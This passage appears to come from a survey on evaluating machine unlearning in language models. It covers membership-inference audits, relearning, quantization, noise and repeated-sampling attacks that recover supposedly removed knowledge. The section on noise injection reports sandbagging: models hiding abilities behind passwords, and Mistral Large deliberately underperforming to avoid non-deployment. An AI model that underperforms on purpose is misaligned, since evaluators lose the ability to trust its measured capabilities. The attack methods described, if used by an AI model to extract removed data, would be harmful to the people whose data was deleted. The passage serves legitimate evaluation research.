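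Newer methods have improved on these results. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a small language model write loss functions as code, trained a model with each one, and had the language model revise the best. Each search tried 65 losses. On the news articles, the model trained with the best loss had a PrivLeak of 4.38%, compared with 108.91% for NPO and 72.93% for SimNPO. It also continued the removed articles about as badly as the reference model (18.56 against 20.75).

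However, the winning model scored 51.24 on questions about the removed articles, while the reference model scored 33.32. The winning model has lost the articles' wording but kept most of the facts, which PrivLeak can't detect because it uses only the text. The good result also depends on searching for a loss that suits this dataset. A loss the same method found for TOFU scored −99.78% on the news articles.

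### Errors that cancel out

An unlearned model can also have a good AUC and still leak information about individual texts. Suppose a forget set has two articles. Across many reference models, the loss averages 3.0 on article A and 2.0 on article B, because B consists mostly of stock phrases. The standard deviation across runs is 0.1 for each article. An unlearned model gives both articles a loss of 2.5.

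The average loss exactly matches that of a model never trained on the articles. If the unseen articles also have losses of 3.0 and 2.0, the AUC is 0.5. But A's loss is five standard deviations too low and B's is five too high, so anyone who knows what loss to expect for each article can identify both.

The remedy that Hayes and colleagues propose is a separate test for each text, which they call U-LiRA. The tester trains many models of the same kind, some that learn and then unlearn the text and some that never see it. The tester then fits a bell curve to the results in each group and compares how well the two curves explain the model under examination:

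probability that the text was unlearned = N(x; μ_u, σ_u) / [N(x; μ_u, σ_u) + N(x; μ_r, σ_r)]

Here x is the model's score for the text, N is the height of the bell curve at x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the unlearned (u) and reference (r) groups. If unlearned models give article A an average loss of 2.5, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tested model gives it 2.6, the unlearned curve is about 1,800 times as high as the reference curve at that score. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that the model unlearned A.

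On image classifiers, the usual test applies one rule to every image, and it was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the usual test's. Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and replies plus 300 made-up ones: random strings, invented private facts (such as Jane Doe's salary) and false statements (such as "the moon is made of cheese and cardboard"). They then unlearned one group at a time. For the private facts and the false statements, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%.

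Excessive unlearning can make a text easier to identify. With one method, the random strings were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning. They became easier to identify from the third pass on, and by the tenth the test was as accurate as before any unlearning, because the strings' losses had become extremely high.

Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by no longer unlearning a string once its probability had fallen below the reference-model average. Many strings kept getting less likely anyway, probably because unlearning the others taught the model to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

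Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people who never asked to have their data removed. In the image experiments, one method made nearly 70% of the retained examples easier to identify as training data than before unlearning.

### Which item was removed, and whether anything was

U-LiRA compares unlearned models with retrained ones, but unlearning changes how a model responds to many kinds of text, including text it never saw. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the comparison into two tests.

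The privacy test measures how well an outsider can tell, using only models that have unlearned something, whether a particular item was among those removed. The efficacy test measures how well an outsider can distinguish an unlearned model's output on the item from a retrained model's. One method, which prunes small weights from an image classifier and retrains the rest, did well on the privacy test and badly on the efficacy test. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of unseen images, the privacy test detected 1.4% of the removed images, barely better than guessing, while the efficacy test detected 23.3%. An outsider could therefore often distinguish the model from a retrained one, but could rarely tell which image had been removed.

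The false-alarm rate matters more here than overall accuracy. A test that identifies 8% of the removed items with certainty and guesses the rest is right only 52% of the time, but the removal has failed for those 8%.

The result also depends on which items are tested. Most training images leave little trace in a model, so a random sample makes unlearning look safe. When Naderloui and colleagues tested SCRUB on random images from one class, U-LiRA detected 1.13% of the removed images at a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected 8.6% when they used images that the model had memorised strongly. Using their own test on those images raised this to 11.8%, so most of the increase came from the choice of images.

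Naderloui and colleagues also ran the tests on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, which had to unlearn seven-token sequences. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, the privacy test identified up to 54% of the removed sequences at a 1% false-alarm rate. But these audits require many extra models (60 in this case), and the researchers think the audits may be impractical for large language models.

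### Planting texts that nobody could guess

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) takes the choice of hard cases further. A model may give a low loss to a comment it never trained on because the comment resembles others. When that happens, removed and unseen comments look alike even before unlearning, so an audit that fails to separate them afterwards is weak evidence that unlearning worked.

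They therefore added texts with the wrong label to the training data, as if someone had marked "I love this movie so much!" as negative. A model is unlikely to predict the wrong label unless it has trained on that example. The models had 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters and classified synthetic comments by the writer's age group or income.

Du and colleagues report that their audit could still identify over 70% of the unlearned texts, with fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 unseen texts. The share was not that high in every setting. In one example with gradient ascent, the share that ordinary U-LiRA could identify fell from 21.01% to 1.63%, while the audit with planted texts still identified 17.23%. Only full retraining removed the texts thoroughly.

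These figures are for a deliberately chosen worst case, and they come from two-label classifiers. Someone's ordinary comment would be harder to identify, because the model could largely have predicted it without training on it.

### Comparing the model before and after

Even perfect unlearning can reveal what was removed if an observer has both the old and new models, though the new model alone might reveal nothing. The definition requires only that the new model look like a reference model. Suppose the old model gives a text a loss of 1.2 and the new one gives it 3.0, while the losses on other texts have hardly changed. The observer can then infer that the developer removed that text.

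Du and colleagues tested an observer who saw only how each model scored a text before and after unlearning. In a test with 64 texts, comparing losses correctly identified about 28 texts per mistake when the developer had retrained from scratch, but only about 5 after gradient ascent. Two other scoring methods reversed the order, with 14 to 18 correct identifications per mistake after gradient ascent and between 4 and 5 after retraining. Even retraining therefore does not protect against this comparison.

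An attacker who has the model's weights from before and after unlearning can try to reconstruct the unlearned text. A training step on a text moves the weights in a direction that depends on the text, so the attacker searches for a text whose unlearning step would point in the same direction as the difference between the two sets of weights. Du and colleagues trained models on 1,000 texts and then unlearned one of the texts. By a measure of word overlap, they recovered 66% to 82% of its words from Pythia-1.4b, depending on the unlearning method and dataset, and 15% to 47% from OPT-1.3b.

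The attacker has to know which unlearning method the developer used, and removing thousands of texts at once would presumably blur the signal. Still, this leak reveals the missing content, not just that something is missing. It is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Right answers without the data

Many evaluations compare an unlearned model with chance or with zero, although even the reference model may guess some answers correctly.

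Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, measured this on TOFU. Their reference model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was never trained on the 20 authors to be forgotten. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed specific information that the question alone didn't imply. By this standard, 95 of the reference model's 400 answers (23.75%) revealed the "forgotten" information.

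One question asks what inspiration the author Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The correct answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The reference model's answer mentioned Baku's "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere". The model had not been trained on this author, but it had learned from the other authors in TOFU what the dataset's answers tend to sound like.

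Kim and colleagues also asked indirect questions, such as what the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books does for a living, without naming the author. They measured plausibility too, meaning the probability per token that the reference model gives to a reply:

| Model | Information given, direct questions | Information given, indirect questions | Plausibility, direct questions |
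|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% | 0.1227 |
| Reference | 23.75% | 3.60% | 0.8582 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 0.00% | 2.05% | 0.0058 |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% | 0.0497 |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% | 0.0001 |

On the direct questions, all three unlearned models give the information less often than the reference model, which was never trained on the data. RMU gives it on only 4% of these questions, but on the indirect questions it gives it almost as often as the original model. The plausibility scores show that none of the three replies like the reference model. RMU's replies to direct questions are so odd that the reference model would almost never produce them.

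Kim and colleagues conclude that matching the reference model isn't good enough, and aim for the model to reveal as little as possible. That makes sense if revealing the words themselves does the harm, as it might with a person's address. But if a model can describe what every other city means to authors from there and never mentions Baku's culture, the gap also shows an observer where to look for what was removed. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", takes the opposite view that unlearning shouldn't suppress an ability the reference model has.

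The baseline can also differ from the expected value in membership inference. In the other half of *MUSE*, the forget set is the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent again reduced the model's question scores to zero, but its PrivLeak was −25%. If that broken model scored all texts alike, giving an AUC of about 0.5, the reference model's AUC must have been above 0.6, meaning it predicted the books less well than the comparison texts, although it had trained on neither. An evaluator who assumed a baseline of 0.5 would have mistaken the reference model's AUC for a sign of excessive unlearning.

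### When there is no reference model

When retraining is too expensive, *Position* recommends using the best available substitute and saying what it does and doesn't approximate. Substitutes include repeating only the training stage that introduced the data, running the experiment on a smaller model, or using a checkpoint saved before the model saw the data.

Repeating one stage of training is often realistic. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that deletion requests typically concern private records that a company used to fine-tune an open model, and seldom pretraining data, most of which is public. The company could repeat the fine-tuning without those records, but an outside evaluator usually can't, because the private data isn't available.

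The outsider can at least download the open model, which never saw the company's records, but that model never saw the retained records either. On TOFU, such a model would not have learned what the answers usually sound like, so it would probably guess fewer of them than the true reference model. An evaluator using it as the baseline would mistake some good guesses for surviving knowledge. A smaller model has a similar problem because it is likely to guess less well than a large one.

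Unseen texts can also stand in for a reference model. If a developer removes a random selection of news articles, a model never trained on them should predict them about as well as unseen articles from the same source, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. This fails when the forget set isn't random, as with one songwriter's songs or one novelist's books.

### No evidence of a difference

Even with a good reference model, a statistical test that finds no significant difference between it and the unlearned model is ambiguous. The two may be alike, or the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. TOFU's test has this weakness. Yang's masked-distillation method passed it when the forget set covered 1% of the authors but failed at 5% and 10%. The method may well work less well on larger forget sets, but the test used 40 questions at 1% and 400 at 10%, so it could also detect much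 smaller differences at 10%.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two models differ by more than an acceptable amount. The evaluator sets that amount beforehand, say 5 percentage points in either direction. The unlearned model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits, which keeps the chance of passing a model whose true difference is outside them to about 5%.

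Suppose both models give the forgotten information in 23.75% of their answers. With 40 questions each, the interval runs from about −16 to +16 points, so the unlearned model fails the equivalence test even though the rates match. With 400 questions each, it runs from −4.95 to +4.95 points, and the model barely passes. An evaluator would need about 1,250 questions for the model to have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are the same. But under an ordinary significance test, a developer could improve the chances of passing by asking fewer questions.

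This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but TOFU's aren't, because it has 20 about each author. It also ignores that the same training procedure can produce different models. Hayes and colleagues made 100 classifiers that had unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of their training data. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90% that the image had been in the training data, but for ten of the classifiers it wrongly indicated that the image hadn't been. A developer who tested only one of those ten would have concluded that the unlearning method worked. Reference models vary in the same way, so the comparison needs several unlearned models and several reference models, and the acceptable difference shouldn't be smaller than the normal variation between reference models.

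Equivalence also holds only for the behaviour the evaluator measured. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), the same unlearned model can get different results depending on whether the evaluator looks at its free-form answers, the most probable option letter or the most probable option text. A developer who has shown equivalence for option letters would need another test for free-form answers.

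## Whether the knowledge returns after retraining, compression or repeated sampling

For facts learned in pretraining, researchers usually have no reference model to compare the unlearned model with. They can instead check whether the missing answers come back when they retrain the unlearned model, round its weights, add noise to the weights, or ask it the same question many times.

Psychologists have long used a similar test on people. Someone who seems to have forgotten a list often relearns it faster than they learn a new one. Psychologists call this advantage savings, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it can reveal memories that recall and recognition tests miss. Neural networks show savings too. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), work going back to Hinton and Plaut in 1987 found that training a network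 on unrelated associations can even restore forgotten ones.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

If a model answers correctly after 50 training steps on the removed facts, it may have kept the answers all along or just relearned them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others. If nobody could work out the tested facts from the retraining facts, any that return must still have been in the weights.

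Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information. Nobody can compute this for a real model, but recovering the answer shows that it isn't zero.

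Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions grouped by subject, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. They trained the model to unlearn all five parts, retrained it on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

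The unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on incorrect facts, with a sentence for each wrong answer to each question. The comparison used unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of the original model's accuracy on retained material. After retraining, these models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model that had received the same retraining.

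The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because a guesser also gets some questions right. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 62%, which restores about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing and is still far too much for knowledge that was supposed to be gone. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back many of the years it had been trained to forget.

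The test could fail if a model hid each fact separately, because exposing some facts might then leave the others hidden. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers, so the facts were certainly still there, and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

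Deeb and Roger expect that a method hiding each fact in a different part of the network could still defeat the test. The choice of facts for retraining may also matter. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that a model learned new facts faster when their subjects gave a clue to the answers, as a type of product does to its manufacturer, but that such facts may do less to restore old ones. This result comes from a single model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

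### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning the whole model. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on incorrect facts, but still high after RMU.

A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%. So gradient ascent and training on incorrect facts may have removed nearly everything that this test can detect.

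Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts added this way easier to remove than facts from pretraining, but they tested only one set of added facts. If they are right, TOFU and the news benchmark may make removal methods look better than they are, because both add the knowledge by fine-tuning first. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoided both benchmarks for this reason in *RepSelect*. But added facts are the right test for a company that wants to delete customer records it used for fine-tuning.

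### When the test teaches the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that relearning tests can teach a model the information they are supposed to detect. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, even though it was released before TOFU existed and so had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

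The study attributes this to patterns that the questions share. For example, the correct option might tend to be the longest or most detailed. Questions about the same author might also have appeared in both groups, as they might have in the TOFU probing tests. In either case, an unlearned model that improved by the same amount would wrongly seem to have kept its knowledge.

The study makes a similar argument about prompts. One attack searches for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before any question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. The attack brought accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%, and the study estimates that encoding this many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers itself.

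This calculation shows only that the string has enough room for the answers. The attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so they had no direct way to put the other answers into it. The study's researchers therefore also trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised the answers. They optimised a string on this copy using seven questions and gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried some information from the copy, or it may have just helped the original model use what it already knew. Optimising another string on a copy that hadn't memorised the answers would help to separate these explanations.

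How much knowledge appears to return also depends on the answer format. With the 100-token string, an unlearned model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but gave the right answer in free text only 26.3% of the time. Retraining also restored accuracy much more when models were scored on the letter they picked than when they were scored on the probability of each option's text, especially after NPO. Deeb and Roger's 88% comes from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show that the retrained models could also write the answers out.

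The first objection does not undermine the birthday experiments, because random birthdays share no useful pattern and the model that had never seen them stayed close to chance. RMU's high recovery rate in those experiments is good evidence that the birthdays were still in the weights. The year questions are also fairly safe from the objection, since knowing one event's year is little help in guessing another's, but they lack a similar control.

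The knowledge can also return after retraining on very little data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites a study by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The five examples covered other material, so they could not have taught the model hundreds of answers.

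The study recommends that evaluators report results in several formats and state how much information a test could add. But that total matters less than how much of it concerns the tested answers. The answers to Deeb and Roger's 628 retraining questions contain about 1,256 bits, and if the facts are independent, none of those bits help answer the other 157 questions.

### Why retraining undoes unlearning

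Retraining on one fact can restore another because a model uses many of the same weights for both. Sondej and colleagues calculated the weight change that would make a small Llama model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris. This change overlapped by 84% with the change for another fact about a capital, but by only 7% to 10% with the changes for facts such as "water contains hydrogen". Unlearning the fact about Paris therefore also suppresses facts about other capitals, and retraining on those helps restore it.

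*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the hidden layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation between the forgotten texts, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components and barely affected the minor ones. Retraining then often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant components, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

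Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% along the second. By this formula the second would also reach 95% after 100 times as many steps, although Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the updates along minor components would largely cancel out.

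Their method removes the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changes the minor ones. The best version combined this with an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions in Deeb and Roger's test:

| | Original | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | Best combination, before | Best combination, after |
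|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The new method alone doesn't account for most of the improvement. On the questions about computer attacks, adding it to RMU reduced accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The best combination without it had an accuracy of 37.2%, and adding the new method lowered this to 31.6%.

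The choice of directions to remove makes some difference. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after retraining was 37.6%. They also report the rise in accuracy during retraining, but this can be misleading because the version with random directions started at 19.9%, which is below chance. It could gain about five points just by guessing at random.

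### Unlearning that survives retraining

Sondej and colleagues' method, RepSelect, also keeps unlearning away from the dominant directions. It adds up the weight updates for the whole forget set, shrinks the strongest directions in the total, and applies the result once. The strongest directions represented common words and broad topics such as viruses and outbreaks, while the weak ones responded to details such as a particular strain of rotavirus. Among the directions they analysed, the 50 strongest contained 33% to 41% of the weight change from the older unlearning methods and 34% of the change from retraining, but about 6% of the change from RepSelect.

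They tested it on three models and five datasets, and measured the average probability per token that a model gave to the correct answer after retraining on similar material. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. This is how Llama 3.1 8B did on the biology questions, including after some milder treatments:

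| Treatment after unlearning | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on similar hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Training on unrelated Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |

After retraining, RepSelect's probability is 13 points below the original model's and NPO's is 2 points below, but NPO had lowered it by only 2.3 points before retraining. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount, and NPO reached that limit before it had unlearned much. So on these questions RepSelect's advantage comes mostly from unlearning more within the limit, not from resisting retraining better. The results for abusive behaviour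 towards animals are better evidence of resistance, because the older methods at first suppressed the behaviour about as well as RepSelect, and retraining then almost completely undid their effect.

With a looser limit, the older methods still left the probability on the biology questions above 11%. RepSelect reduced it to 0.5%, but the model's score on a general exam fell from 71% to 49%.

Sondej and colleagues also designed two attacks based on how RepSelect works, and neither recovered as much of the knowledge as ordinary retraining did. Other researchers may find better attacks. A low probability after retraining also doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because there is no version of Llama 3.1 that never learned the biology to compare it with. Such a model might give the answers a probability of 3.8%, or a higher or lower one.

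### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Unlike retraining, it can't teach the model anything about the answers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that 4-bit versions of unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision ones.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so the weight is the same in the 4-bit versions of the original and unlearned models. Eight bits give 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, and the two weights stay different. Rounding to 4 bits is therefore especially likely to undo unlearning that makes many small changes to avoid damaging the model.

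Rounding also damages knowledge that nobody has tried to remove. It lowered the original model's score on questions about the BBC news articles to be forgotten from 63.9 to 54.4. An unlearned model would therefore probably score no higher than about 54 after rounding, so an evaluator should compare it with the rounded original.

The same comparison shows that rounding to 4 bits removed most of NPO's small effect in Sondej and colleagues' results. This is easy to miss because NPO's probability rose by only 0.3 points, but the original model's fell by 1.3, so the gap between them shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. RepSelect's gap shrank only from 14.0 points to 12.8.

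If rounding the weights doesn't bring an answer back, this shows only that the changes to the weights were large enough to survive rounding. Even large changes could only be blocking an answer that the model still encodes elsewhere.

### Adding noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to the weights of models that were underperforming. Such noise normally makes a model worse, but if something is suppressing a model's ability to answer, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability.

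Researchers tested models at 100 increasing levels of noise, with five random draws at each level, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This ratio can exceed 1 by luck, since it uses the best of many results. It ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models trying to answer correctly, and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to do badly. It was 3.1 and 5.0 for two models whose developers had trained them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

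Mistral Large underperformed without being directly told to. After reading a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well in arithmetic, it solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30.

A high ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it isn't always evidence of hidden knowledge. The ratio of 10.3 came from a model answering four-option science questions. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Noise that only made the model guess at random would raise its score to 25%. The noisy model's accuracy is evidence of what the model encodes only if it is clearly above chance.

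Tice and colleagues didn't test unlearned models. The closest evidence comes from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which added noise to unlearned models' activations rather than their weights. The noise recovered a little of the forgotten information, and adding a direction meant to reverse unlearning recovered much more. The researchers derived this direction from authors in the retain set to avoid putting the forgotten facts back in. Noise can therefore fail to restore an answer that a more targeted change would.

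### Asking the same question 128 times

Most tests of unlearning make the model choose its most likely token at every step, so they see only one reply. Chatbots usually sample, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much more this reveals. If S₁ to S_k score how fully each of k replies gives the forgotten answer, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

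which is the expected score of the most revealing reply. To estimate it, they sampled 200 replies to each question. If c of the 200 give the answer away, the chance that a random selection of k replies includes at least one of them is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

With two revealing replies out of 200, this is 1% for one reply and 87% for 128.

Repeated sampling can recover an answer if unlearning has made its first word unlikely but not the words that follow. The model will usually start differently, but when it does sample that first word, it often completes the answer with high confidence.

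These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B after it unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. Each figure is the share of questions for which at least one reply gave the answer:

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 32 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Reference, never trained on these authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
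| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the reference model also gives 62.2% of the answers within 128 replies, by guessing. NPO exceeds that by 12.3 points, which suggests some knowledge remained. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the reference model.

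RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples replies during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that reveal the answer. It prevents nearly all leaks, but it also suppresses guesses that a model would make without knowing the answer.

An attacker who samples 128 replies still has to recognise the correct answer among them. The test compares each reply with the known answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Repeated sampling is most dangerous when the attacker can check guesses or when the correct answer comes up more often than any other.

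Sampling settings also affect how much repeated sampling reveals. Many programs choose only from the most likely tokens, using just enough of them to reach a total probability called top-p. On TOFU, with top-p at 0.2, repeating a question revealed almost nothing new. An evaluator who used only that setting could miss most of the leakage.

If many samples reveal nothing, the model may be broken. On the biology questions from WMDP, an NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% however many times Reisizadeh and colleagues asked, and its free-text replies were gibberish. The wording of the question may also be the reason. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) rewrote prompts to emphasise the words most closely connected with the forgotten fact. Taking only the most likely reply to these prompts recovered about twice as much as random sampling.

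### How fast a model without the knowledge learns it

To interpret how fast a model relearns material, an evaluator has to know how fast a model learns it for the first time. Developers can produce a model for this comparison by removing documents on the topic before pretraining. Deeb and Roger called this impractical for existing models because it means repeating all of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports filtering pretraining data for new open-weight models, concluding that it gives them safeguards that resist tampering.

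With a filtered model for comparison, an evaluator can calculate savings:

savings = 1 − (steps the unlearned model needs) / (steps the filtered model needs)

If the filtered model needs 1,000 training steps to answer 60% of the questions and the unlearned model needs 200, the savings are 80%. The unlearned model may have kept the answers, but the savings could also come from a difference in background knowledge. A filter removes whole documents, so the filtered model may also have learned less about viruses in general. An unlearned model that still has this background could learn the missing details quickly even if it had lost all of them.

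Slow relearning is just as ambiguous, because unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly, including facts it never knew. Some methods are also designed to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. They tried more learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods, and found settings at which retraining raised accuracy to the level reached by fine-tuning the original model.

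Training on false answers can help separate these explanations. Suppose an evaluator trains one copy of an unlearned model to say that Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party in 2005, which is correct, and another copy to say 2004. Both copies start with the same damage and the same background knowledge. If the correct answer is learned faster across many such questions, the model may still encode the correct answers. They might also be easier to learn because they fit better with other things the model knows, so the evaluator should repeat the experiment on the filtered model. If correct answers have a larger advantage in the unlearned model than in the filtered one, that would be evidence that the unlearned model had kept the answers themselves.
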